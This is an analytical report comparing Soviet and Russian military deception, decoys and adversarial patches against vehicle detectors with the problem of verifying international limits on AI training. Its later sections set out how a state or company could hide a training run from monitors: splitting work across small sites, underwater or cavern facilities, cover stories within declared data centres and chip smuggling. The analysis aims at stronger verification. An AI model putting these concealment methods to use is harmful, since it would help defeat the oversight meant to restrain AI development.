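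Many officials still did not believe that Russia would invade. Gustafson and colleagues write that President Zelensky's administration and French defence intelligence thought almost until the last moment that Moscow was bluffing or would not dare. The French had followed the build-up closely but judged that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Putin had other options. The head of German foreign intelligence was in Ukraine when the invasion began. In *Why didn’t Ukraine fall?*, Watling recalls officials in Paris and Berlin complaining of Anglo-American hysteria and another Iraq.

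The French correctly judged how much invading Ukraine would hurt Russia, but Putin weighed the risk differently than they expected, and better photographs would not have shown them how he weighed it. American estimators had made much the same mistake about Cuba in September 1962.

Russia misled the Ukrainian government about where the main attack would come. The government expected a period of political destabilisation followed by a limited offensive in the Donbas, in the east. Zabrodskyi and colleagues judge that the Russian deception plan "largely succeeded" in keeping Ukrainian forces away from the capital, which gave the Russians a twelve-to-one advantage north of Kyiv. They call their report testimony rather than scholarship, and two of them took part in Ukrainian decision-making, so they may prefer to attribute the error to Russian deception rather than Ukrainian misjudgement. There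 were warning signs, since the US government expected an attack on Kyiv.

Secrecy about the invasion of Ukraine harmed Russia's own forces. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that even deputy chiefs of the General Staff learned of the plan only a few days in advance. Russian units crossed the border poorly prepared for what they had to do, much like the Soviet regiments that arrived in Cuba with skis.

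### Painted aircraft

By the autumn of 2023, Ukrainian drones had attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia, and outlines of Tu-95 bombers appeared on the concrete at one of them, Engels. Africk surveyed satellite images in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine* and found painted aircraft at several other bases, some in colour and some much cruder.

At Belbek, in Crimea, an analyst identified four real MiG-31 interceptors and four painted ones, which cast no shadows (Meduza, *Satellite images of Russian airfield in annexed Crimea show fighter jets painted*, 2023). At Kirovskoe, also in Crimea, real aircraft kept landing on top of painted ones, according to a British defence ministry update reported by Forces News. The ministry also published a picture of a submarine in port beside its painted silhouette (Forces News, *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*).

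None of these decoys fooled the people who wrote about them. This is only limited evidence that Russian decoys fail, because a decoy that fooled every analyst would not be in the reports. Still, a drawing that casts no shadow is unlikely to deceive anyone with a sharp image and time to study it.

Russia may have painted fake fighter jets on its airfields to fool machines. Business Insider's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* quotes Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, who thinks the paintings are probably meant to fool one-way attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft shapes. The War Zone, a military news site, suggests they could also be meant to fool missiles with infrared image-matching sensors, but doubts that a flat shape would work well against them. Neither source cites a drone or missile that hit a painting instead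 of an aircraft.

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 at Engels with car tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. Some cruise missiles carry a sensor that compares the scene ahead with a stored picture of the target. The tyres break up the aircraft's outline, so the scene matches the stored picture less well. The Black Sea Fleet apparently tried the same idea with dark paint on its warships, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

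The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed this purpose. Her account is more credible than a Russian boast would be, but it does not show that any missile missed because of the tyres. Militarnyi's *Russians continue to draw aircraft at airfields* quotes a critic named Tumanov, who calls the drawings and tyres useless against optical satellites and drones.

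Counting hits on aircraft with and without tyres would be a better test. Some of the evidence exists from June 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases. Moscow claimed to have repelled most of the attacks but admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases. Janes checked the losses against video of the strikes and satellite images from before and after. But neither side has much reason to publish a comparison from which the other could learn which weapons or defences work.

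### Wooden launchers

The evidence for a Ukrainian decoy is better. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was building wooden replicas of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official said the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibrs within a few weeks, and that Ukraine was making more decoys.

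The newspaper had seen photographs of the replicas, but the missile count comes from an unnamed Ukrainian official. The figure may well be right, since Ukraine could count missiles landing on its own territory. But Ukraine also had a reason to publicize the decoys, because a Russian operator who has read about wooden launchers may hesitate to fire at a real one.

The replicas only had to look right through a drone's camera. The real launchers were mobile and very valuable, so the Russians had good reason to fire before checking further. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that Russian forces were also slow to combine information from different sources and that their commanders rewarded dishonest reports. An officer could therefore report a destroyed launcher and move on, which would help the same trick work again.

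### How recognition software makes mistakes

To build a recognition system, engineers collect thousands of images and mark the objects they want it to find, such as cars. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's output matches the marks. Given a new image, the network calculates a score for each part of it. The system reports a car only if a score is above a set threshold, so an object that scores slightly below it goes unreported.

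The score depends on patterns that appeared with cars in the training images, which may include the road or a shadow as well as the car. An unusual pattern can therefore lower the score even when a person can still see the car clearly. An adversarial patch is a pattern that a computer has designed to lower the score.

A painted aircraft is meant to cause a false alarm rather than a missed detection. Experiments on patches that hide vehicles therefore provide little evidence of how often software would mistake a painting for a bomber.

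Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally inserted patches into overhead photographs of cars in a side street. They tested YOLOv3, a widely used detector they had trained on a public collection of overhead car images. Its mean average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, fell from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11 per cent.

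Random patterns also reduced it, to between 20 and 40 per cent. Woo and Lee conclude that the designed patterns caused most of the decline in the detector's performance. Their measurements of the detector's confidence support this, but the precision figures are less clear. On car roofs, a random pattern lowered precision by 36 percentage points and the designed ones by 50 to 52, so much of the drop came from simply covering the roof.

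They also report results for printed patches on three real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up, though their table credits these results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, a substantial drop, though lower confidence does not always mean a missed car. Patches on the ground around the car reduced confidence most in the digital test, but roof patches generally worked better outdoors, probably because they moved with the car and stayed in view.

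In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) set stricter limits on what an attacker could make, restricting their patches to colours that a particular printer could reproduce and to the size of a vehicle's flat surfaces. They tested the patches on simulated drone images taken from 19 to 63 metres up and compared each one with an ordinary decal of the same size.

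Against four detectors, the designed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the share of vehicles missed. Having an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern, accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success.

The patches worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing a box around each vehicle. But the effect faded quickly as the camera rose. With the camera almost directly overhead, a patch succeeded against one such model 69 per cent of the time below 30 metres and about 4 per cent above 50 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

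On 24 test images, patches designed for each individual image always succeeded, while a single printable patch meant for every vehicle succeeded on 42 per cent. Somebody hiding a real vehicle does not know the exact angle, height and light of the next photograph, so the 42 per cent figure is more realistic, though it still comes from favourable overhead views.

In the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 trials at simulated heights within the tested range succeeded. Decals that worked 12.1 per cent of the time, as in the comparable simulation, would still fail 21 times in a row in about one of every 15 such tests, so the result does not prove that the decals fail outside the simulator. The researchers also warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

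None of these tests used satellite images. A two-metre decal was about 36 pixels across in the simulation, but it would be about seven pixels across in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, which is about as sharp as commercial images get. Most of a fine pattern would blur away at that size. Patches are therefore probably a bigger problem for low-flying drones than for satellites, although larger patterns on roofs or runways might survive.

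### Checking one sensor against another

A painted aircraft imitates only how a real one looks in an ordinary photograph taken from above. A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. The metal body and upright tail of a real aircraft return a strong echo, while paint returns little more than the concrete beneath it. Militarnyi notes that Ukraine's armed forces also use radar satellites. Heat sensors can distinguish a painting from an aircraft that has just landed, because the real aircraft's engines are still warm.

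Comparing images taken over time is perhaps the simplest way to spot a decoy. Russian crews spent months applying some of the drawings, and Africk describes plane-shaped white "canvases" that they painted later. An analyst with older images could see the decoy being made and then notice that it never moved. Repeated images could also expose a wooden launcher if nobody moves it or creates the activity that Soviet manuals prescribed around a dummy.

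If a decoy has an even chance of passing each of three independent checks, it will pass all three only one time in eight. The builder can improve the odds by adding metal to produce a radar return and a heater to produce an infrared signature, but these make the decoy more expensive and harder to move. The checks may also share a weakness. If several cameras photograph the same well-made replica in daylight, it may look real in every image.

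Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that layers of sensors make concealment on the battlefield "exceedingly difficult to sustain". They advise armies to spread out, move quickly or use hardened shelters. Ukraine dispersed its ammunition, aircraft and air defences at the start of the war and saved many of them, while the Russians struck 75 per cent of its fixed defence sites within 48 hours. Moving is not an option for a large building such as a data centre.

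Human reviewers are good at catching false alarms. If software reports eight interceptors at Belbek, a person can see in the image that four have no shadows. Reviewers are much less useful when the software misses something, because they normally look only at what it has flagged. To find a vehicle hidden by a patch, somebody has to check a sample of the images in which the software found nothing. In video, software can also compare successive frames, as Woo and Lee suggest, since a car that briefly disappears and then reappears in the same place should be checked again.

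## What monitors of AI development can observe

Companies train the largest AI models in buildings full of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and use as much electricity as a city. Photographs give a monitor a good idea of whether such a building exists and how big it is. They reveal very little about what its chips are doing and nothing about the finished model, but many of the limits now under discussion depend on how the chips are used or what the model can do.

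### Proposals to slow AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said a real pause in AI development would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). The next month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown.

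Several more specific proposals followed that autumn. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). A group of more than two dozen academics wants chipmakers to stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and to make only chips that run existing ones. Two of them explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

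Checking these limits would require very different evidence. Inspectors could check a ban on certain chips at the factories, but they would also have to account for chips already sold. They could not check a limit on perplexity without access to the model. Outsiders could hardly check Anthropic's delay or its waiting period, because the company's data centres would keep running other work and would look the same from the air.

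Most published schemes limit compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that this is a stand-in for restricting dangerous development directly, which they would prefer. They think no one yet understands AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

Washington would want to know whether China was catching up in AI, so it would need good intelligence even if, as some analysts suspect, it does not need a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, which suggests that a slower American frontier would slow China too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), by contrast,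 argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work.

### The US–China talks

Neither the United States nor China has to declare its AI data centres to the other, report its training runs or admit inspectors. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

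US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The first round of talks was due on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

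An incident channel is limited by each side's willingness to report its own failures. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding was not in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government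 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, since a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that a computer approved.

Trump's position is unsettled. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". China wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Trump and Xi expect to meet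 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

For now, then, each government has to rely on what it can collect without the other's permission.

### How large is a training run?

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations (mostly multiplications and additions) over 100 days, using chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity.

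In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates one gigawatt with the demand of around a million American homes, so this run would use as much electricity as around 200,000 homes.

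A real site gives a similar figure. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A whole facility typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the speed assumed above, Omaha could finish the run in 73 days.

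The Omaha site is far from the largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put Elon Musk's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. The run in the example needs just over a fifth of that power, so a monitor who watched only the few largest sites in the world could miss a run of this size.

How much hardware a monitor has to look for depends on the agreement's limit on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which set such a limit. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Of the other three, one sets the limit at 10²⁵ and two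 set it at 10²⁷. The table converts each limit into chips and power, using the same assumptions as the example.

| Training operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (the example) | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |

The hardware for the smallest of these runs would fit into about three 12-metre shipping containers, so the draft treaty would put chips into monitored facilities rather than rely on finding forbidden runs from outside. Monitoring would begin at a capacity of 16 H100s.

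### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then identify the type of cooling and count the units, and where possible the fans on each unit, according to TechSpot. They use a model to estimate the whole facility's power from these counts. Company disclosures, regulatory filings and the dates when chips became available help the researchers estimate which chips are inside and how much computing they can do.

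Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, mixes the company's usual buildings with rented space and weatherproof tents. Epoch AI estimated the site at 691 megawatts using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not publish exactly how it analyses the pictures, so its estimates would be hard for other researchers to reproduce.

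Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, but a half-empty building may have as much cooling equipment as a full one. Infrared images help a little, since working equipment is warm. Neither ordinary nor infrared images reveal whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The user can also be uncertain even when the owner is known, as at Google's Omaha site, where Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

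Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant. Such equipment is unusual on a small building, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a single container.

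Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for the limit is thin. It comes from image-recognition software that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The study also tested the software on ordinary data centres, whose owners were not trying to hide them.

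### Electricity, chips and paperwork

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Anyone with a utility's records can look for this pattern, but a foreign monitor would need the utility's cooperation or a spy inside it. Refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has counted 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A steady load of 200 megawatts therefore narrows the search but doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Operators who generate their own electricity do not appear in the utility's records, but they need turbines and fuel, which are often visible.

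The chips are easier to count where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

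Tracking the chips that companies have sold is harder, because sales records are much better at showing who bought a chip than where it is. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total.

They are also weak evidence of who is using it. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies were getting access to American chips through data centres in third countries (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). American records may also soon reveal less about China. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own.

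Permits and company announcements can show a project's owner, cost and planned size long before it opens. These sources are most useful where governments publish permits and companies want to impress investors. A secret military project would probably leave few such records. Small facilities also leave fewer than large ones.

### Intercepts and insiders

Intercepted messages and human sources are the main way to learn about use and capability without entering the building. An engineer's message might reveal the size of a training run or a new model's test results. But finding no such messages proves little, because a careful project can encrypt its traffic or keep it off outside networks. An intelligence agency also cannot easily share its evidence without exposing its sources and methods, a problem American negotiators had with Soviet missile telemetry.

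Insiders can explain what photographs don't show, as the defectors from Biopreparat did. The chance that one comes forward depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 per cent, and with 500 it is about 63 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure is invented, and a government can lower the real chance by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely or telling each of them very little.

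### Inspection and checks on the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how governments could check each other's AI projects if they agreed to allow access. Based on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, it describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully built, could detect violations without the others.

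| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | unsolved technical problems, and each side may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | the analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
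| Whistleblower programmes | staff can report violations and have protection if they do | depends on the number and loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews with staff | inspectors look for inconsistencies | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

A company would first declare a training run and keep records of it. Inspectors would repeat parts of the run on trusted computers and check whether the results match. They would then add up the operations in all the declared work and compare the total with the amount implied by the sensors' power readings. If the chips performed more operations than the company declared, some of the work is missing from its records.

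The method has to be very accurate. If the calculations for the example run could be wrong by 5 per cent, the company could hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations within that error. Two of the four proposed treaties allow fewer operations than that for an entire run.

Inspection is also the best way to judge capability. If inspectors can establish which model a training run produced, they can test that model directly. Otherwise, a company could give them a weaker one.

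Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon because they need little new technology. The technical layers will take much longer. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers have solved many problems, such as designing tamper-proof enclosures and detecting records faked to pass the partial reruns. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which experts try to defeat the proposed checks. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such testing among the work to be done.

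Until then, inspectors have a crude alternative. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all the chips are in known buildings, inspectors can cut the power to any they cannot verify and check that it stays off. This would work, but it would also stop legitimate use, and few governments would readily agree to it.

### Undeclared projects

The equipment in Baker and colleagues' first three layers doesn't help if inspectors don't know about the building that holds the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, verification is likely to fail first at finding such buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from a research group at Oxford, is one of the broader plans they compare. It adds satellite and aerial surveillance, monitoring of power use and human intelligence to inspections and chip tracking. But Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does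 not show how well this combination would work against a state trying to hide its chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They do not give a probability. They also suggest that perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing of owners, which sets a rough ceiling on the size of any secret cluster. That ceiling is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could carry out nearly seven runs like the example at once. However, most of those chips probably belong to small companies and are scattered widely.

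*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how a state might hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. It concludes that an underwater site is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, because satellites would probably see the construction at sea. Mines and excavated caverns would be easier to maintain, and the state could pass off the digging as civil engineering or mining. An ordinary industrial building would be the simplest option, because lorries and workers attract no attention there.

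An industrial building used to hide AI computing would still risk detection, because it would need the power and have to get rid of the heat. The best candidate would be a site that already had a heavy power supply and large cooling equipment for some other purpose, so monitors could sensibly start with a list of such sites.

### Smaller and scattered training runs

All these judgements may become outdated, because a given model requires less and less hardware. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha will have the capacity of 904,000 H100s, with its computing hardware drawing 395 megawatts. At that ratio the example run would need only about 80 megawatts, including cooling. If better training methods also cut the number of operations to a tenth, it would need about 8 megawatts, which is below the limit for reliable satellite detection.

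A patient developer can reduce a training run's signature without new technology. Spreading the original run over a year instead of 100 days would reduce its needs to about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts. The developer could also keep the 100-day schedule and divide the work among 21 sites, each using less than 10 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Training across distant sites normally requires sending a lot of data between them, which monitors might notice, but researchers are developing methods that need much less.

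Koopmanschap and Barten accept most of this objection, and expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable as the compute needed for a violation falls. Their main reply is that chip tracking is less affected, because a registered chip is as easy to follow in a group of 100 as in a group of 100,000. However, a cheat who needs only 100 chips has a better chance of stealing them.

Splitting a project across sites also gives monitors more chances to detect it. If each of the 21 sites had only a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, monitors would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. But that site would be a small data centre, one of thousands like it, and monitors would still have to show that it was part of a larger project. The extra staff may be a more serious risk for the cheat, because any of them could reveal what the site was for.

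The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. If this slowed the discovery of more efficient methods, limits on compute would stay useful for longer. But research is harder to observe than a data centre, since much of it needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for those sold before tracking began. Each year without tracking adds to the number of those chips, which is a good reason to start before any treaty exists.

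## Which Soviet methods could mislead monitors of AI development

Soviet deception worked best where it exploited a weakness in the observer. In 1962 the Americans could not see into a ship's hold, so the missiles crossed the Atlantic unidentified. The launch sites near San Cristóbal stayed secret for less than a month because they were on open ground that the Americans could photograph. The same methods will mislead monitors of AI only if those monitors have the same or similar weaknesses.

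Few authors have compared Soviet deception with the problem of monitoring AI development. The closest work is probably Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear and biological arms control but does not discuss maskirovka. Judgements about how particular Soviet methods would work against AI monitors are therefore mostly inference.

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A government could cheat by training in a building monitors do not know about, or by using a declared data centre for an undeclared run.

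### Physical camouflage

Camouflage worked in Belorussia in 1944 because German aircraft came rarely and Soviet units moved at night and hid under trees by day. A large data centre cannot move, takes a long time to build, and gives off heat whenever it is running. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day.

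Soviet missile officers warned in 1961 that a launch site was easiest to spot during construction. Even a data center that nobody could see once it was running would be visible while it was being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working cluster on the seabed, except in shallow, calm water. But the builders would need large pressure hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills. They would also need one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the power cables.

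A hidden data centre would also need constant repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Engineers have to fix many of these faults by hand, so people and spare parts would keep arriving while the site was in use.

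A small data centre doesn't need nets or paint because it looks like thousands of others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s, and that 335 to 1,325 use more than 10 megawatts. Monitors are more likely to find a small site through chip sales than through photographs. Soviet camouflage would therefore not help hide data centres, because it would fail for a large new one and is unnecessary for a small one.

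### Dummy sites

Major Gudimov's nine dummy guns drew 117 bombs in 1943 because the Germans attacked them without looking more closely. Monitors of AI can watch a suspicious building for months, so a dummy data center would have to use real electricity to deceive them. Imitating the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at 200 megawatts for 100 days, would take 480 million kilowatt-hours. A dummy might also provoke a demand for inspections, which a cheater would presumably rather avoid.

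Dummies are more useful against someone who is counting chips. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. The Cipher Brief cites reports from the same outlet that smugglers bought servers for "phantom data centers" in Southeast Asia. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows how often the trick worked.

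These dummies depended on a check that was brief or announced in advance. Inspectors who arrive unannounced and test the chips would be much harder to fool. Import records can also expose a shortage without a visit. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Dummies are therefore relevant to AI monitoring as a way to satisfy an inventory, but not as a way to draw satellites away from the real site.

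### Cover stories

A good cover story needs an innocent activity that looks the same as the forbidden one. Biopreparat's cover story lasted for years because its laboratories also did civilian work. The men who landed in Havana in 1962 posing as agricultural specialists knew nothing about irrigation, so their story could not have lasted long.

AI developers already have such an activity. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He cites the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI between the two, because a large cluster is easy to spot but it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

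This supports the claim that disguising the use of a declared data centre is easier than hiding a large data centre. The cheat would not need a secret building, stolen chips or an unexplained power supply. But declaring a site lets inspectors in. Google's Omaha data centre could finish the example run in 73 days if it did nothing else. If inspectors could account for all but 5 per cent of its computing, the hidden run would be limited to that 5 per cent and would take four years.

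The claim is therefore true for a monitor who has only satellite images, but much less certain for one who has reliable meters and records from inside the building. Even then, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained amounts across all of a company's sites. If the company could train across 20 sites as large as Omaha, an unexplained 5 per cent at each would again be enough to complete the run in 73 days.

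A cover story also has to suit the organisation using it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a major AI company claiming to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations could arouse suspicion. By the same logic, the safest cover would be the company's normal business, since it trains models and uses them to answer customers' questions every day. Inspectors could compare that story with customer traffic, sales and what the staff say.

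False cargo labels are a simpler kind of cover story, and smugglers already use them for chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) reports shipments relabelled as tea or toys and sent through shell companies. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. If the figure were right, those chips could complete the example run in about 145 days.

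Cover stories carry over to AI development better than any other Soviet method. The NSA detected the false claims of Soviet ships that said they were carrying farm equipment by comparing their declarations with their movements, but a box of chips is much harder to follow than a freighter. Prosecutors have still found some of the chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, they have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

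### Secrecy among staff

The planners of Anadyr could withhold the plan from more than 40,000 men because they controlled where the men went and whom they met. A military AI project might manage something similar, but a company whose employees go home every evening could not.

An AI project might not need to control everyone so closely. Technicians can replace failed parts without knowing what the chips are calculating, just as the sailors did not have to know what was in the hold. The researchers who design a training run would be the people most worth interviewing, because they do have to know.

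*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and a search of financial records for signs of hiring or chip rentals. It also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project and catch researchers who are willing to join. After a few stings, researchers would have good reason to suspect that a genuine offer was a trap.

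Foreign intelligence services could also expose a hidden AI project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes organisations of more than 1,000 people that could recruit agents at every level of a rival's AI project. The article is about theft from an American project, but a service that recruits somebody to steal a model also learns that the model exists.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. MIRI wants an international agreement, so it may be inclined to think cheating is difficult.

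Biopreparat is a good reason to be less confident. Suppose 1,000 people had known its real purpose, and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of telling the West in any year. About 32 would have done so between its foundation in 1973 and 1989. Pasechnik was apparently the first, in 1989. A closed state can evidently keep the chance far below 0.2 per cent.

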